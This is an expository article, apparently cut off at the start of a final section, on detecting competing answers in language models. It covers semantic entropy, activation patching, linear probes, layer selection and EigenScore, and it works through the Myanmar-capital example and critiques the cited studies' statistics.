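# Detecting competing answers in a language model from its hidden activations

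## Background: sampled answers, hidden states and the reasons answers differ

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, and people use it to answer questions. If asked the same question ten times, it may give the same answer every time or alternate between two. Someone who asks only once sees one fluent answer and no sign of the other, so researchers have looked for ways to detect competing answers. The most common method compares the text of several answers and counts how many different claims they make. Other methods use activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each word. They measure how far apart the activations of different answers are, sort them into groups, or test whether there is more than one group.

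### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are word pieces, often of three or four characters (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

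Between the text and those probabilities stands a stack of layers, each a block of arithmetic with its own fixed weights. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Latent Semantic Clustering for Scaling Test-Time Computation of LLMs*, write the computation for the token at position $i$ as

$$h^{i,0}=e^i+p^i,\qquad h^{i,\ell}=\text{Block}^{(\ell)}(h^{i,\ell-1}),\qquad P(\text{next token})=\text{softmax}(W h^{i,L}).$$

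Here $e^i$ is a list of numbers that stands for the token, and $p^i$ is a list that encodes its position. Each of the $L$ layers takes the list from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on a revised list of the same length. The matrix $W$ turns the last layer's list into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The list $h^{i,\ell}$ is the hidden state, or activation, of token $i$ at layer $\ell$.

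Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 1,536 numbers for every token, so a single token produces 43,008 numbers in total. The several answers a model gives to one question are its candidate answers. Taking the hidden state at one token and one layer from each of ten candidate answers gives ten points in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

Chance enters at the draw, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If $z_j$ is the raw score of token $j$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

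$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1, and falls to 0.55 at 2. Temperature acts after the last layer, so it changes the probabilities for the next token but not the hidden states of the text so far. The individual draws depend on a seed, the starting number of the random number generator, so a different seed may give a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, and one more at 0.1 that they used as the model's best answer.

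### Ten answers to one question

The question "What is the capital of Myanmar?" might have ten candidate answers, five naming Naypyidaw and five naming Yangon. Naypyidaw is correct. Yangon is the country's largest city and was its capital until the mid-2000s.

The even split is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but models do give different answers to this question. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the opening "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" and sampled 20 continuations at temperature 0.7. Three named Naypyidaw and 17 named Yangon. The same model was more evenly split on the capital of Ivory Coast, with eight correct answers, seven wrong ones and five that fit neither class.

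The ten answers might instead all name Naypyidaw in different words ("It's Naypyidaw", "Myanmar's capital is Naypyidaw" and so on). Nine might name Naypyidaw and one Yangon, or all ten might each name a different city.

Semantic entropy reduces each set to one number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a procedure: sample answers, put those with the same meaning into one group, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other, given the question. For a question $x$ with groups $c$,

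$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x),$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$. Kuhn and colleagues obtained it by adding up the model's own probabilities for the answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues added a version that needs only a count, so that five answers out of ten give a probability of 0.5, and found that it performed about as well. With counts, the tie gives −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693, and the nine-to-one split gives −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. The last column of the table divides by ln 10, the most that ten answers can reach. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses this scaling to make samples of different sizes comparable.

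| Ten candidate answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases of "Naypyidaw" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine Naypyidaw, one Yangon | 9, 1 | 0.325 | 0.141 |
| Five Naypyidaw, five Yangon | 5, 5 | 0.693 | 0.301 |
| Ten different cities | ten groups of 1 | 2.303 | 1 |

Without the grouping step, the ten paraphrases would score 2.303, the same as ten different cities. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 if each wording is counted separately and 0.33 if the first two are grouped together.

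The entropy estimate also depends on how the groups are weighted. The 2023 paper averaged −ln *p* over the groups, counting each group equally. On the nine-to-one split that average is 1.204, well above the 0.693 of the tie, so a single stray answer produces a higher estimate than an even split. OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, reported that weighting each group by its probability, as in the formula above, gave much better results. This appears in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the group's blog post accompanying the 2024 paper.

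Even with the better formula, a value near 0.693 is weak evidence of a contest between two answers. Eight answers of Naypyidaw and one each of Yangon and Mandalay give 0.639, which is almost the same value for a rather different situation. Ten draws is also a small sample. A model that names Naypyidaw 15% of the time, the rate in Akarlar's sample, has about a one in five chance of never naming it in ten draws.

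### Why answers differ

Sometimes answers differ only in wording. The grouping step is meant to remove these differences but does so imperfectly. When asked for the launch date of the digital service of BSkyB, a British broadcaster, Meta's LLaMA 2 gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others, and Farquhar and colleagues' procedure counted this as a disagreement. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) raises the related problem of nested answers. For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse, so the two are put in separate groups even though they are compatible.

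In the Myanmar case, the likely cause is missing knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a real five-to-five split of this kind. The question was which energy transformations take place when someone turns on a battery flashlight. Five answers gave the sequence as electrical energy to chemical energy to light, and the other five started with chemical energy, then electrical energy, then light. The second sequence is right because a battery stores chemical energy, which the first five answers missed.

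An ambiguous question can also make a model's answers differ, even when the model isn't missing any knowledge. Nan and colleagues give the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July of that year, when Arthur Meighen took over, so each name is correct on one reading of "in 1920". To separate such cases from knowledge gaps, they showed all the candidate answers to a second model and asked it for the likely cause of the disagreement. They then rewrote the questions more clearly and sampled again. Disagreement fell sharply on the questions the second model had labelled ambiguous, and hardly changed on those it had attributed to missing knowledge. Both the labelling and the resampling check used more information than the number of different answers.

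A clear question may also have several correct answers. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two, and a model that knows both could split ten answers evenly between Royalists and Parliamentarians. The example comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), in which Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of matched questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version with several, and a version too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. The measures include semantic entropy, and none of them uses hidden states. Where several answers were valid, the uncertainty scores rose even when the model answered correctly. On the vague questions, the scores stayed below those for plain errors, because the models almost never asked for clarification and tended to answer one reading consistently.

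Finally, experts may understand a question in the same way and still disagree, as two radiologists may over the same scan. A model's answers may not reflect this disagreement, because it may give one side's view ten times, which yields a semantic entropy of 0. In *CoE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that each model in a group may be confident in a different answer, and that no single model's entropy will reflect the disagreement. Existing classifications tend to leave out expert disagreement. Nan and colleagues sort uncertainty into ambiguity, knowledge gaps and a mixture of the two, and *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides it into ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in sampling.

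The number of groups alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. The flashlight, Canadian prime minister and English Civil War examples could each produce two groups of five answers, with an entropy of 0.693. The answer can also be wrong when there is only one group, because a model that learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not address such errors.

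### AUROC

Researchers usually judge a score such as semantic entropy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Let the positive cases be questions that a model got wrong. Say two such questions have entropies of 2.303 and 0.325, and two questions that the model got right have entropies of 0 and 0.693. That makes four pairs of one wrong and one right. The wrong one has the higher entropy in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. (In Farquhar and colleagues' tests semantic entropy averaged 0.790.)

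Most studies of semantic entropy treat wrong answers as the positive class. A score could be good at finding wrong answers but poor at finding questions with two rival answers or questions that divide experts, so a high AUROC for detecting wrong answers is not evidence about how well the score detects either kind of question.

### Why look at activations

Sampled text can already reveal a disagreement, so reading activations needs a justification. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that converting hidden states to text inevitably discards some of the meaning. In the small Qwen model, the last hidden state holds 1,536 numbers, and sampling reduces this to one token. The word "Yangon" looks the same whether its first token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.5. However, the token probabilities would recover that information, so its loss is a poor argument for using hidden states. The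 stronger claim is that hidden states carry information about an answer's meaning that the probabilities do not, and only experiments can settle whether this is true.

The other argument for using hidden states is that they take less computation and memory to compare than texts do. Comparing texts for meaning usually requires a second model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and Farquhar and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all share a meaning and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. According to OATML, the whole procedure, including sampling, takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. The model already produces hidden states when it generates the answers. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on steps in solutions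 to school mathematics problems. Grouping the steps took about 0.13 seconds and 1.5 gigabytes of memory with DeBERTa, and 0.007 seconds and almost no extra memory with hidden states.

Those figures somewhat overstate the saving, because the model must still generate every candidate answer, and Kuhn and colleagues considered the compute needed for comparisons small next to that. In Lee and colleagues' work, hidden states have a second advantage that may matter more, since they depend on the question as well as the answer, whereas DeBERTa, given the solution steps without the problem, put equivalent steps into separate groups. Adding the problem to DeBERTa's input did not fix this.

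Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for someone with access to the model's internals. The hidden states are also hard to interpret because they depend on wording as well as meaning. Ten paraphrases of "Naypyidaw" produce ten different points, just as ten different cities do, so a distance between two points does not establish that the answers disagree.

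## Where and when competing answers separate inside the model

A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Ten candidate answers to the question about Myanmar's capital all follow the same prompt, so at each layer they have the same hidden state at the prompt's last token. Their hidden states can differ only from the first token where the answers differ. For example, "It's Naypyidaw" and "It's Yangon" share every hidden state up to and including the one at "It's".

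On a shared server the match is only approximate. Servers usually process several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round each intermediate result, a different order gives a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this as a frequent reason why identical requests get slightly different scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) illustrates the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks although the prompt was always the single letter "x". Rounding therefore sets a small minimum on any measured spread, which researchers can lower by generating all the candidate answers on one machine with a fixed batch size.

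### Which token to read

Comparing candidate answers requires a hidden state from each answer, taken at one token or averaged over several. The last prompt token gives only one hidden state per question, so it can't be used for this comparison, though some methods use it to predict whether the answers will differ.

The first answer token is the earliest place where answers can differ, but comparing them there can mislead. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigned probabilities of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", each of which can begin an accepted name for the building, and 0.312 to "Mos", which begins a wrong answer. Three correct answers could therefore have different hidden states at their first token. Different answers can also share a first token, as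 "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine" do, and have identical hidden states there.

Wrong answers often start with the same token as the right answer. Yeom and colleagues collected wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models and kept those where the tokens that could start the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In about 80% of these, the first token fitted the right answer and the error came later. The models always chose the most likely token, so the share may differ for sampled answers.

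The first token of a longer answer may have nothing to do with its content. When Yeom and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in complete sentences, the tokens that could begin the right answer had almost no probability until the step where that answer appeared in the sentence. This step is difficult to find automatically, since it was the point of greatest uncertainty about the next token in only 20% of the answers.

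The last token should be useful because it comes after the whole answer, but generated text often repeats itself or drifts off topic by the end. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, got better results from the last token of the first sentence. They also cite earlier work in which the token that names the answer did best, though finding that token requires either the correct answer or a second model. Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose one, but it includes words that precede the answer. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), the last token gave a higher AUROC than averaging in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.24.

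These comparisons all concern detecting wrong answers, and a different token may be best for telling two rival answers apart. For a short answer such as a city name, the name's last token seems the natural choice, because by then the model has processed the whole name and little else.

### Sampling one prompt twenty times

The Myanmar example comes from an experiment that directly examined when answers separate. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts of six kinds and had Qwen2.5-1.5B continue each one 20 times at temperature 0.7. A keyword search sorted the continuations into correct, false and neither. A prompt counted as split if it produced at least two correct and two false continuations, and 27 of the 61 did.

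| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts | Split | False share in the split prompts' samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," | 14 | 12 | 49% |
| Invented subject | "The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes" | 22 | 8 | 78% |
| Factual | "The capital of Kazakhstan is" | 14 | 4 | 54% |
| Arithmetic | "Calculate: 47 × 23 =" | 4 | 2 | 18% |
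| Common misconception | A popular belief about the Great Wall | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Chained facts | "The language spoken in Brazil is" | 4 | 0 | – |

The counts come from Akarlar's full list of prompts. The paper's summary table lists 13 split false-premise prompts, which would bring the total to 28. Only the four factual prompts, on the capitals of Myanmar, Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Ivory Coast, come close to being plain questions with two competing answers. In the largest group, the continuation either accepts a false statement or rejects it.

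For each split prompt Akarlar aimed to store six correct and six false runs, with the hidden states at every layer and step. Step 0 is the last prompt token and step 1 is the first generated token. At each step, Akarlar averaged the next-token probabilities within each group and measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the average probabilities of token $j$ in the false and the correct runs. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The divergence was 0 at step 0 for every prompt. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed it passed a threshold of 0.5 at step 1, and in two arithmetic prompts it did so at step 2.

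This result follows almost automatically from the procedure. After the first token of "Yangon", the likely next token is the rest of that name, which is not the likely continuation after the first token of "Naypyidaw". The predictions therefore differ even if nothing deeper has separated. Two correct runs would also diverge at once if one began "Naypyidaw" and the other "It's Naypyidaw". Akarlar acknowledges that the first different token changes the model's input, and that the method shows the consequences of the fork but not its mechanism.

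The experiment lacks a control that gives the same answer in different words. If correct and false runs lay further apart than two sets of correct runs with different wording, the extra distance could reflect the answer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) forces a correct and an incorrect one-token answer onto the same question and compares the two at every layer. This design could supply the control with a small change, the addition of a second correct wording.

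Two continuations can diverge in wording well before or after their answers diverge. Akarlar quotes a correct and a false continuation of the Amazon prompt that both begin with "it", so their hidden states are identical at step 1. In the correct one, the next words are "is called the Amazon River", and the denial that the river flows through Europe comes only later.

The paper also measures separation in the hidden states themselves, with a version of a statistic called Cohen's *d*:

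$$d=\frac{\lVert\bar h_{\text{false}}-\bar h_{\text{correct}}\rVert}{s}.$$

Cohen's *d* is the distance between the two groups' average hidden states divided by $s$, the "pooled standard deviation". In ordinary uses, 0.8 counts as large. Here, *d* was about 0 at step 0, rose first in layers 20 to 27 at step 1, and was above 50 in all layers by step 5.

Akarlar does not define $s$ further, so it is unclear how far a *d* above 50 exceeds noise. Suppose $s$ is the standard deviation σ of a single coordinate, and that both groups of six runs come from the same distribution. The variance of each coordinate of the difference between the averages is σ²/6 + σ²/6 = σ²/3. Over 1,536 coordinates, the typical length of the difference is σ√(1,536/3), or 22.6σ. Noise alone would give a *d* of about 23, and 50 would be roughly twice that. If $s$ instead measures the scatter of whole vectors, σ√1,536, noise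 would give about 0.58, and 50 would be more than 80 times that. The single-coordinate reading is more plausible, because runs within a group differ in wording and should therefore scatter widely, and it makes a *d* above 50 much less impressive than it looks.

### Copying hidden states from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a difference in hidden states influences what the model writes next or is only a by-product of the different words. The experimenter copies the hidden state at a single layer and step from one run of a prompt into another run of the same prompt, then lets the model continue. If the answer changes more often than it would by chance, the copied state influenced it.

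Akarlar did this at step 1 for eight of the split prompts, with three trials each, which gives 24 trials per layer.

| Change made | Outcome | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False state into a correct run, layer 20 | 87.5% became false | 21 of 24 | 69.0–95.7% |
| Correct state into a false run, layer 24 | 33.3% became correct | 8 of 24 | 17.9–53.3% |
| Correct state from a different prompt into a false run | 12.5% became correct | 6 of 48 | 5.9–24.7% |
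| State from another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% became correct | 3 of 24 | 4.3–31.0% |
| No change, prompt sampled again | 10.4% correct | 5 of 48 | 4.5–22.2% |

Akarlar concludes that a false answer resembles a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Copying the correct state at four consecutive steps raised the correction rate at layer 20 from 12.5% to 33.3%, which is consistent with this conclusion.

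The 87.5% has no baseline, because the 10.4% is how often fresh samples were correct and so applies only to corrections. Akarlar also ran the experiment at layer 20 alone, varying the step from 0 to 4, and the results give a rough estimate of the missing baseline. At step 0 the two runs have identical hidden states, so patching replaces a vector with a copy of itself. Corruption was still between 58% and 67% at every step, which means about 60% of these runs turned false without any effective change. The average corruption rate over the 28 layers, 68.5%, is only a little higher.

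Both headline figures also come from the best of 28 layers. The average correction rate was 16%. If every layer had that true rate and the layers' results were independent, the best layer would still reach 8 out of 24 more than half the time. The same holds for the other figure, where the average was 68.5% and the best layer reached 21 out of 24. Akarlar's comparison of 33.3% with 10.4% gives a *p*-value of 0.025, without correcting for the 28 layers tried.

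Repeats of a single setting also give different results. For layer 20 at step 1, the paper reports corruption rates of 87.5% in one place and about 58% in another, and correction rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per setting. The experiment is weak evidence that hidden states at the first token steer the answer, and even weaker evidence that the model is harder to move away from a false answer than from a correct one.

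### What the prompt's hidden state predicts

The activation at the last prompt token might indicate how often a model's answers will be false, although it cannot distinguish between candidate answers. Akarlar trained a linear probe on this activation to predict the share of each prompt's answers that were false, using only the other 60 prompts for training. At layer 15, the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of 0.776. When Akarlar shuffled the actual shares among the prompts 1,000 times, no shuffle produced a correlation that high.

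Akarlar also sorted the 61 hidden states at layer 15 into five groups without using the labels. The average share of false answers ranged from 0.07 in a group of six factual prompts to 0.83 in a group made up mostly of invented subjects. A group of 13 false-premise prompts, with an average of 0.46, included nearly all the split prompts of that kind. The groups overlap considerably, and five was the number of groups that best explained the shares of false answers.

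Most of the probe's overall correlation seems to come from the kind of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 within the invented-subject prompts, −0.20 within the false-premise prompts, and 0.45 within the factual prompts, which could still be chance. Predicting each prompt's share from the average of the other prompts of its kind matches the headline result without using the hidden states, giving a correlation of 0.84 on Akarlar's counts. The six kinds explain 75% of the variance in those shares, compared with 55% for the five groups.

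Whether a prompt is split is the more relevant target for detecting competing answers. For this target, the probe's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.78 in the later layers, well below the 0.94 it reached for prompts that mostly led to false answers. Scoring each prompt by the share of split prompts of its kind gives an AUROC of about 0.75, though this is slightly inflated because each prompt counts towards its own score. The probe may therefore only be recognising prompts with a false premise, which are easy to identify.

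### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so the split may come hundreds of tokens into the text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to locate it. The researchers sample many new continuations from each token of one complete response and count the final answers. They found single tokens after which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went from low to high confidence in one answer.

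In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.2 3B. One question was what percentage profit or loss a book makes at a price of 25.75 if it makes a 10% profit at 27.50. The right answer is a 3% profit. The text of the model's answer was compatible with either a profit or a loss until the 114th token, "loss", where the distribution of final answers shifted sharply from a 3% profit to a 3% loss.

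They then tested whether a linear probe could predict this distribution from the model's hidden state at each token, without resampling. The probe's average error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.11, with the best results in the middle layers. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, and a probe on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, reading the same text gave 0.19.

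The gap between 0.11 and 0.19 is only modest evidence that hidden states contain information about the coming answer that the text does not, because most of the predictive information was available to the other model too. The experiment also covered only ten questions, and Zur and colleagues trained and tested each probe on different tokens of the same answer, where neighbouring tokens are very similar.

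*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) reports a more gradual separation. The paper groups reasoning texts by the solution they reached and averages their hidden states at every 10% of the way through. These averages start close together and move steadily apart, while averages of ordinary text representations overlap for most of the way. Individual texts can still split suddenly at one token, because if they do so at different points, the averages over many texts will separate gradually.

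### Which layer to read

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured at what depth in the network an answer becomes visible. The study used 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database, chosen so that many questions share an answer. The 62 answers were countries, cities, languages and sports. Four models answered the questions, always choosing the most likely token, and Rana recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token after each layer.

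For every answer $a$, Rana computed a centroid, the average hidden state of the questions that the model answered with $a$:

$$c_a=\frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a}h_q.$$

Rana computed the centroids from half of the people, towns and other subjects. For each question about the other half, Rana checked whether the nearest centroid was the one for the model's answer. Rescaling the states beforehand kept a few very large coordinates from dominating the distances. The share of questions that passed the check jumped at a single layer in each model.

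| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Share one layer earlier | Share at the jump | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

With the answers shuffled among questions, the share was only 6% to 8%. Guessing from the question's spelling alone reached 11% to 18%. Rewording the questions made no difference in Llama-3.1-8B, and a country's centroid from questions about people also worked for towns and films. The jump was 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer.

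Questions continue to gather into groups after the jump. Rana also measured separation by dividing the average squared distance between centroids by the average squared distance of questions from their own centroid. This ratio rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value, unusually steeply around the jump and then more slowly for about ten more layers. The groups should therefore be clearer some way past the jump than at the jump itself.

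Rana then tested whether the model uses these positions. For questions with a wrong answer, Rana shifted the hidden state by the vector from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's. At 90% of the way through the network, this produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while random changes of the same size did so in 2% to 4%. Before the jump, the shift worked in at most 1% of cases. With 121 to 233 questions per model, this is much firmer evidence than Akarlar's 24 trials. Timing may explain part of the difference in success, because Rana intervened before the model had written anything, while Akarlar patched after the first token of the false answer.

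The groups in *The Shape of Wisdom* consist of different questions, each answered once, so its results don't directly apply to several candidate answers to one question. Its rewording control varied the wording of the questions but not the answers. Comparing ten sampled answers to one question would require hidden states from the answer tokens, where the wording differs. The study doesn't establish that the hidden states for "Naypyidaw" and "It's Naypyidaw" would gather around one centroid there.

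One finding comes close to showing two competing answers at once. Some wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right option when the same question came with four choices. For near misses, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the hidden state at the jump, compared with fourth to eighth nearest for other wrong answers. This ranking distinguished near misses from other wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking the answers by the model's output probabilities gave 0.77 to 0.82, so the hidden state added little to the probabilities here.

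Earlier work had found a similar change of organisation halfway through the network. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) grouped the hidden states at the last prompt token for 9,181 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It compared these groups with the subjects and with the answer letters, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

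Groups in a model's hidden states can reflect the topic of a question or the letter of an answer, depending on the layer. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, with five worked examples in the prompt, the groups matched the subjects with an index of 0.82. In the second half of the network, the groups could match the answer letters instead. After fine-tuning (further training on questions of this type), the index for the letters was about 0.25 in the 8B model and 0.45 in the 70B model. With worked examples and no fine-tuning, it stayed below 0.05 in the 8B model but reached 0.35 to 0.40 in the 70B model.

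Doimo and colleagues suggest that the match with answers is weak because, when a model is uncertain, many hidden states lie close to the boundary between two options and blur the peaks. If the same happens with sampled answers, groups will be hardest to see on questions where answers compete.

Their study also found a peak in intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of points, around layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. This is close to the jump Rana found at layer 15 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues use such peaks to choose a layer. In their models, the intrinsic dimension often peaked twice, once in the middle layers and again near the output. They attribute the first peak to meaning and the second to the wording of the next token, so they choose the layer at the first peak.

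The rule needs no labelled answers, and in the reported tests it picked the best or nearly the best layer for detecting wrong answers. That layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied considerably with the model and the dataset. A layer that works for one model is therefore a poor default for another, and failing to find groups at a single layer is weak evidence that none exist.

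## Scoring the spread of the answers and sorting them into groups

Some methods reduce the hidden states of the ten candidate answers to a single number that grows with their spread. Others sort the hidden states into groups, which can replace the text-based groups in semantic entropy. A wide spread does not imply separate groups, because points scattered evenly along a line can be spread about as widely as points in two tight groups.

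### EigenScore

Chen and colleagues introduced EigenScore in 2024, and later work uses it as a baseline. They sampled ten answers per question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. If $z_i$ is that vector for answer $i$ and $m_i$ is the average of its coordinates, the first step is a ten-by-ten matrix of similarities,

$$\Sigma_{ij}=(z_i-m_i)\cdot(z_j-m_j),$$

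where the subtraction takes $m_i$ from every coordinate of $z_i$. The score is

$$E=\frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\lambda_i,$$

with $K=10$ answers, $\alpha=0.001$ and $I$ the identity matrix. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I$. Each one measures how much of the answers' combined squared length lies along one of ten perpendicular directions. Ten identical answers occupy a single direction, which leaves nine eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ at 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so $\alpha$ sets a floor of 0.001.

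The formula centres each answer's vector separately, shifting its coordinates so that they average 0. It doesn't subtract the average of the ten answers, so most of what they have in common stays in the matrix. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, uses the same centring in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*.

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the entropy of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution depends on the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. This argument fits two competing answers poorly because a Gaussian has only one peak. A Gaussian's covariance matrix also describes variation around the average answer, but EigenScore never subtracts that average.

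In the Myanmar examples, suppose every hidden state has length 1 and coordinates that average 0, answers naming the same city have identical hidden states, and answers naming different cities have perpendicular ones. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are then the group sizes, followed by zeros. For the five-to-five split, the score is (2 ln 5.001 + 8 ln 0.001)/10 = −5.20.

| Ten candidate answers | Eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ above 0 | EigenScore | Rescaled to 0–1 | Semantic entropy divided by ln 10 |
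|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Naypyidaw | 10 | −5.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine Naypyidaw, one Yangon | 9, 1 | −5.31 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Five Naypyidaw, five Yangon | 5, 5 | −5.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Ten different cities | ten of 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

A clean two-way split barely changes EigenScore. Lifting one eigenvalue from the floor to 1 adds about 0.69, whereas moving from a nine-to-one split to an even one adds only 0.10. The score therefore depends mostly on how many directions the answers occupy, and very little on how many answers lie along each.

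The score also doesn't distinguish two groups from a continuum. Ten unit vectors spaced at equal angles between the Naypyidaw vector and the Yangon vector score −5.24, almost the same as the tie. Subtracting the average answer first would change the four scores in the table to −6.91, −6.16, −6.06 and −0.69, and the tie would still be near the bottom of the range.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) replaces the log-determinant with the effective rank, which is usually defined as $e$ raised to the entropy of the matrix's singular values after dividing them by their sum. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues in the table. The four Myanmar cases have effective ranks of 1, 1.75, 2 and 10, which are much easier to interpret than log-determinants because a clean tie counts as two directions. The method can also pool hidden states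 from several layers of each answer into one matrix.

### How wording affects the spread

Real paraphrases don't have identical hidden states. Suppose wording accounts for a tenth of each vector's squared length, in a direction no other vector shares. Ten paraphrases of "Naypyidaw" then score −1.84, far above the −5.20 of a five-to-five split with no variation in wording. A five-to-five split with the same variation as the paraphrases scores −1.53. If the share due to wording rises to a fifth, the ten paraphrases score −1.23, which is higher than the split with a tenth. The effective rank has the same weakness. With a tenth of the squared length due to wording, it is 5.8 for the paraphrases and 6.5 for the split.

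Chen and colleagues list the sampled answers and eigenvalues for some of their test questions, so we can check this on real data. In nearly every case, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of different strings among the ten answers, regardless of what the strings mean. The paper's scores use base-10 logarithms, so multiplying them by 2.303 makes them comparable with the scores above. The last column below gives the semantic entropy from counting the answers by meaning, with England and Britain treated as one answer.

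| Question | Ten sampled answers | EigenScore (base 10) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the princes who chose the Holy Roman emperor called? | All "electors" | −2.63 | 0 |
| From whom did the United States win independence? | "England", "Britain" and "Great Britain" | −2.23 | 0 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Five Welch, four McCarthy, one Stalin | −1.85 | 0.943 |
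| When did they stop saying Mass in Latin? | Nine 1969, one 1965, in six wordings | −1.59 | 0.325 |

The cut-off that worked best for detecting wrong answers was −1.74. With that cut-off, EigenScore flags the question about Mass as inconsistent, although nine of its ten answers agree, and classes the question with five votes for Welch and four for McCarthy as consistent. Both results are right for EigenScore's intended purpose of detecting wrong answers, because the dataset counts 1969 as wrong and Joseph Welch is the correct answer. But for detecting competing answers, it ranked the two questions in the wrong order.

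The cut-off is also specific to the model, because the formula doesn't rescale the hidden states. Vectors ten times as long have eigenvalues a hundred times as large, while the floor stays at 0.001.

### EigenScore's results

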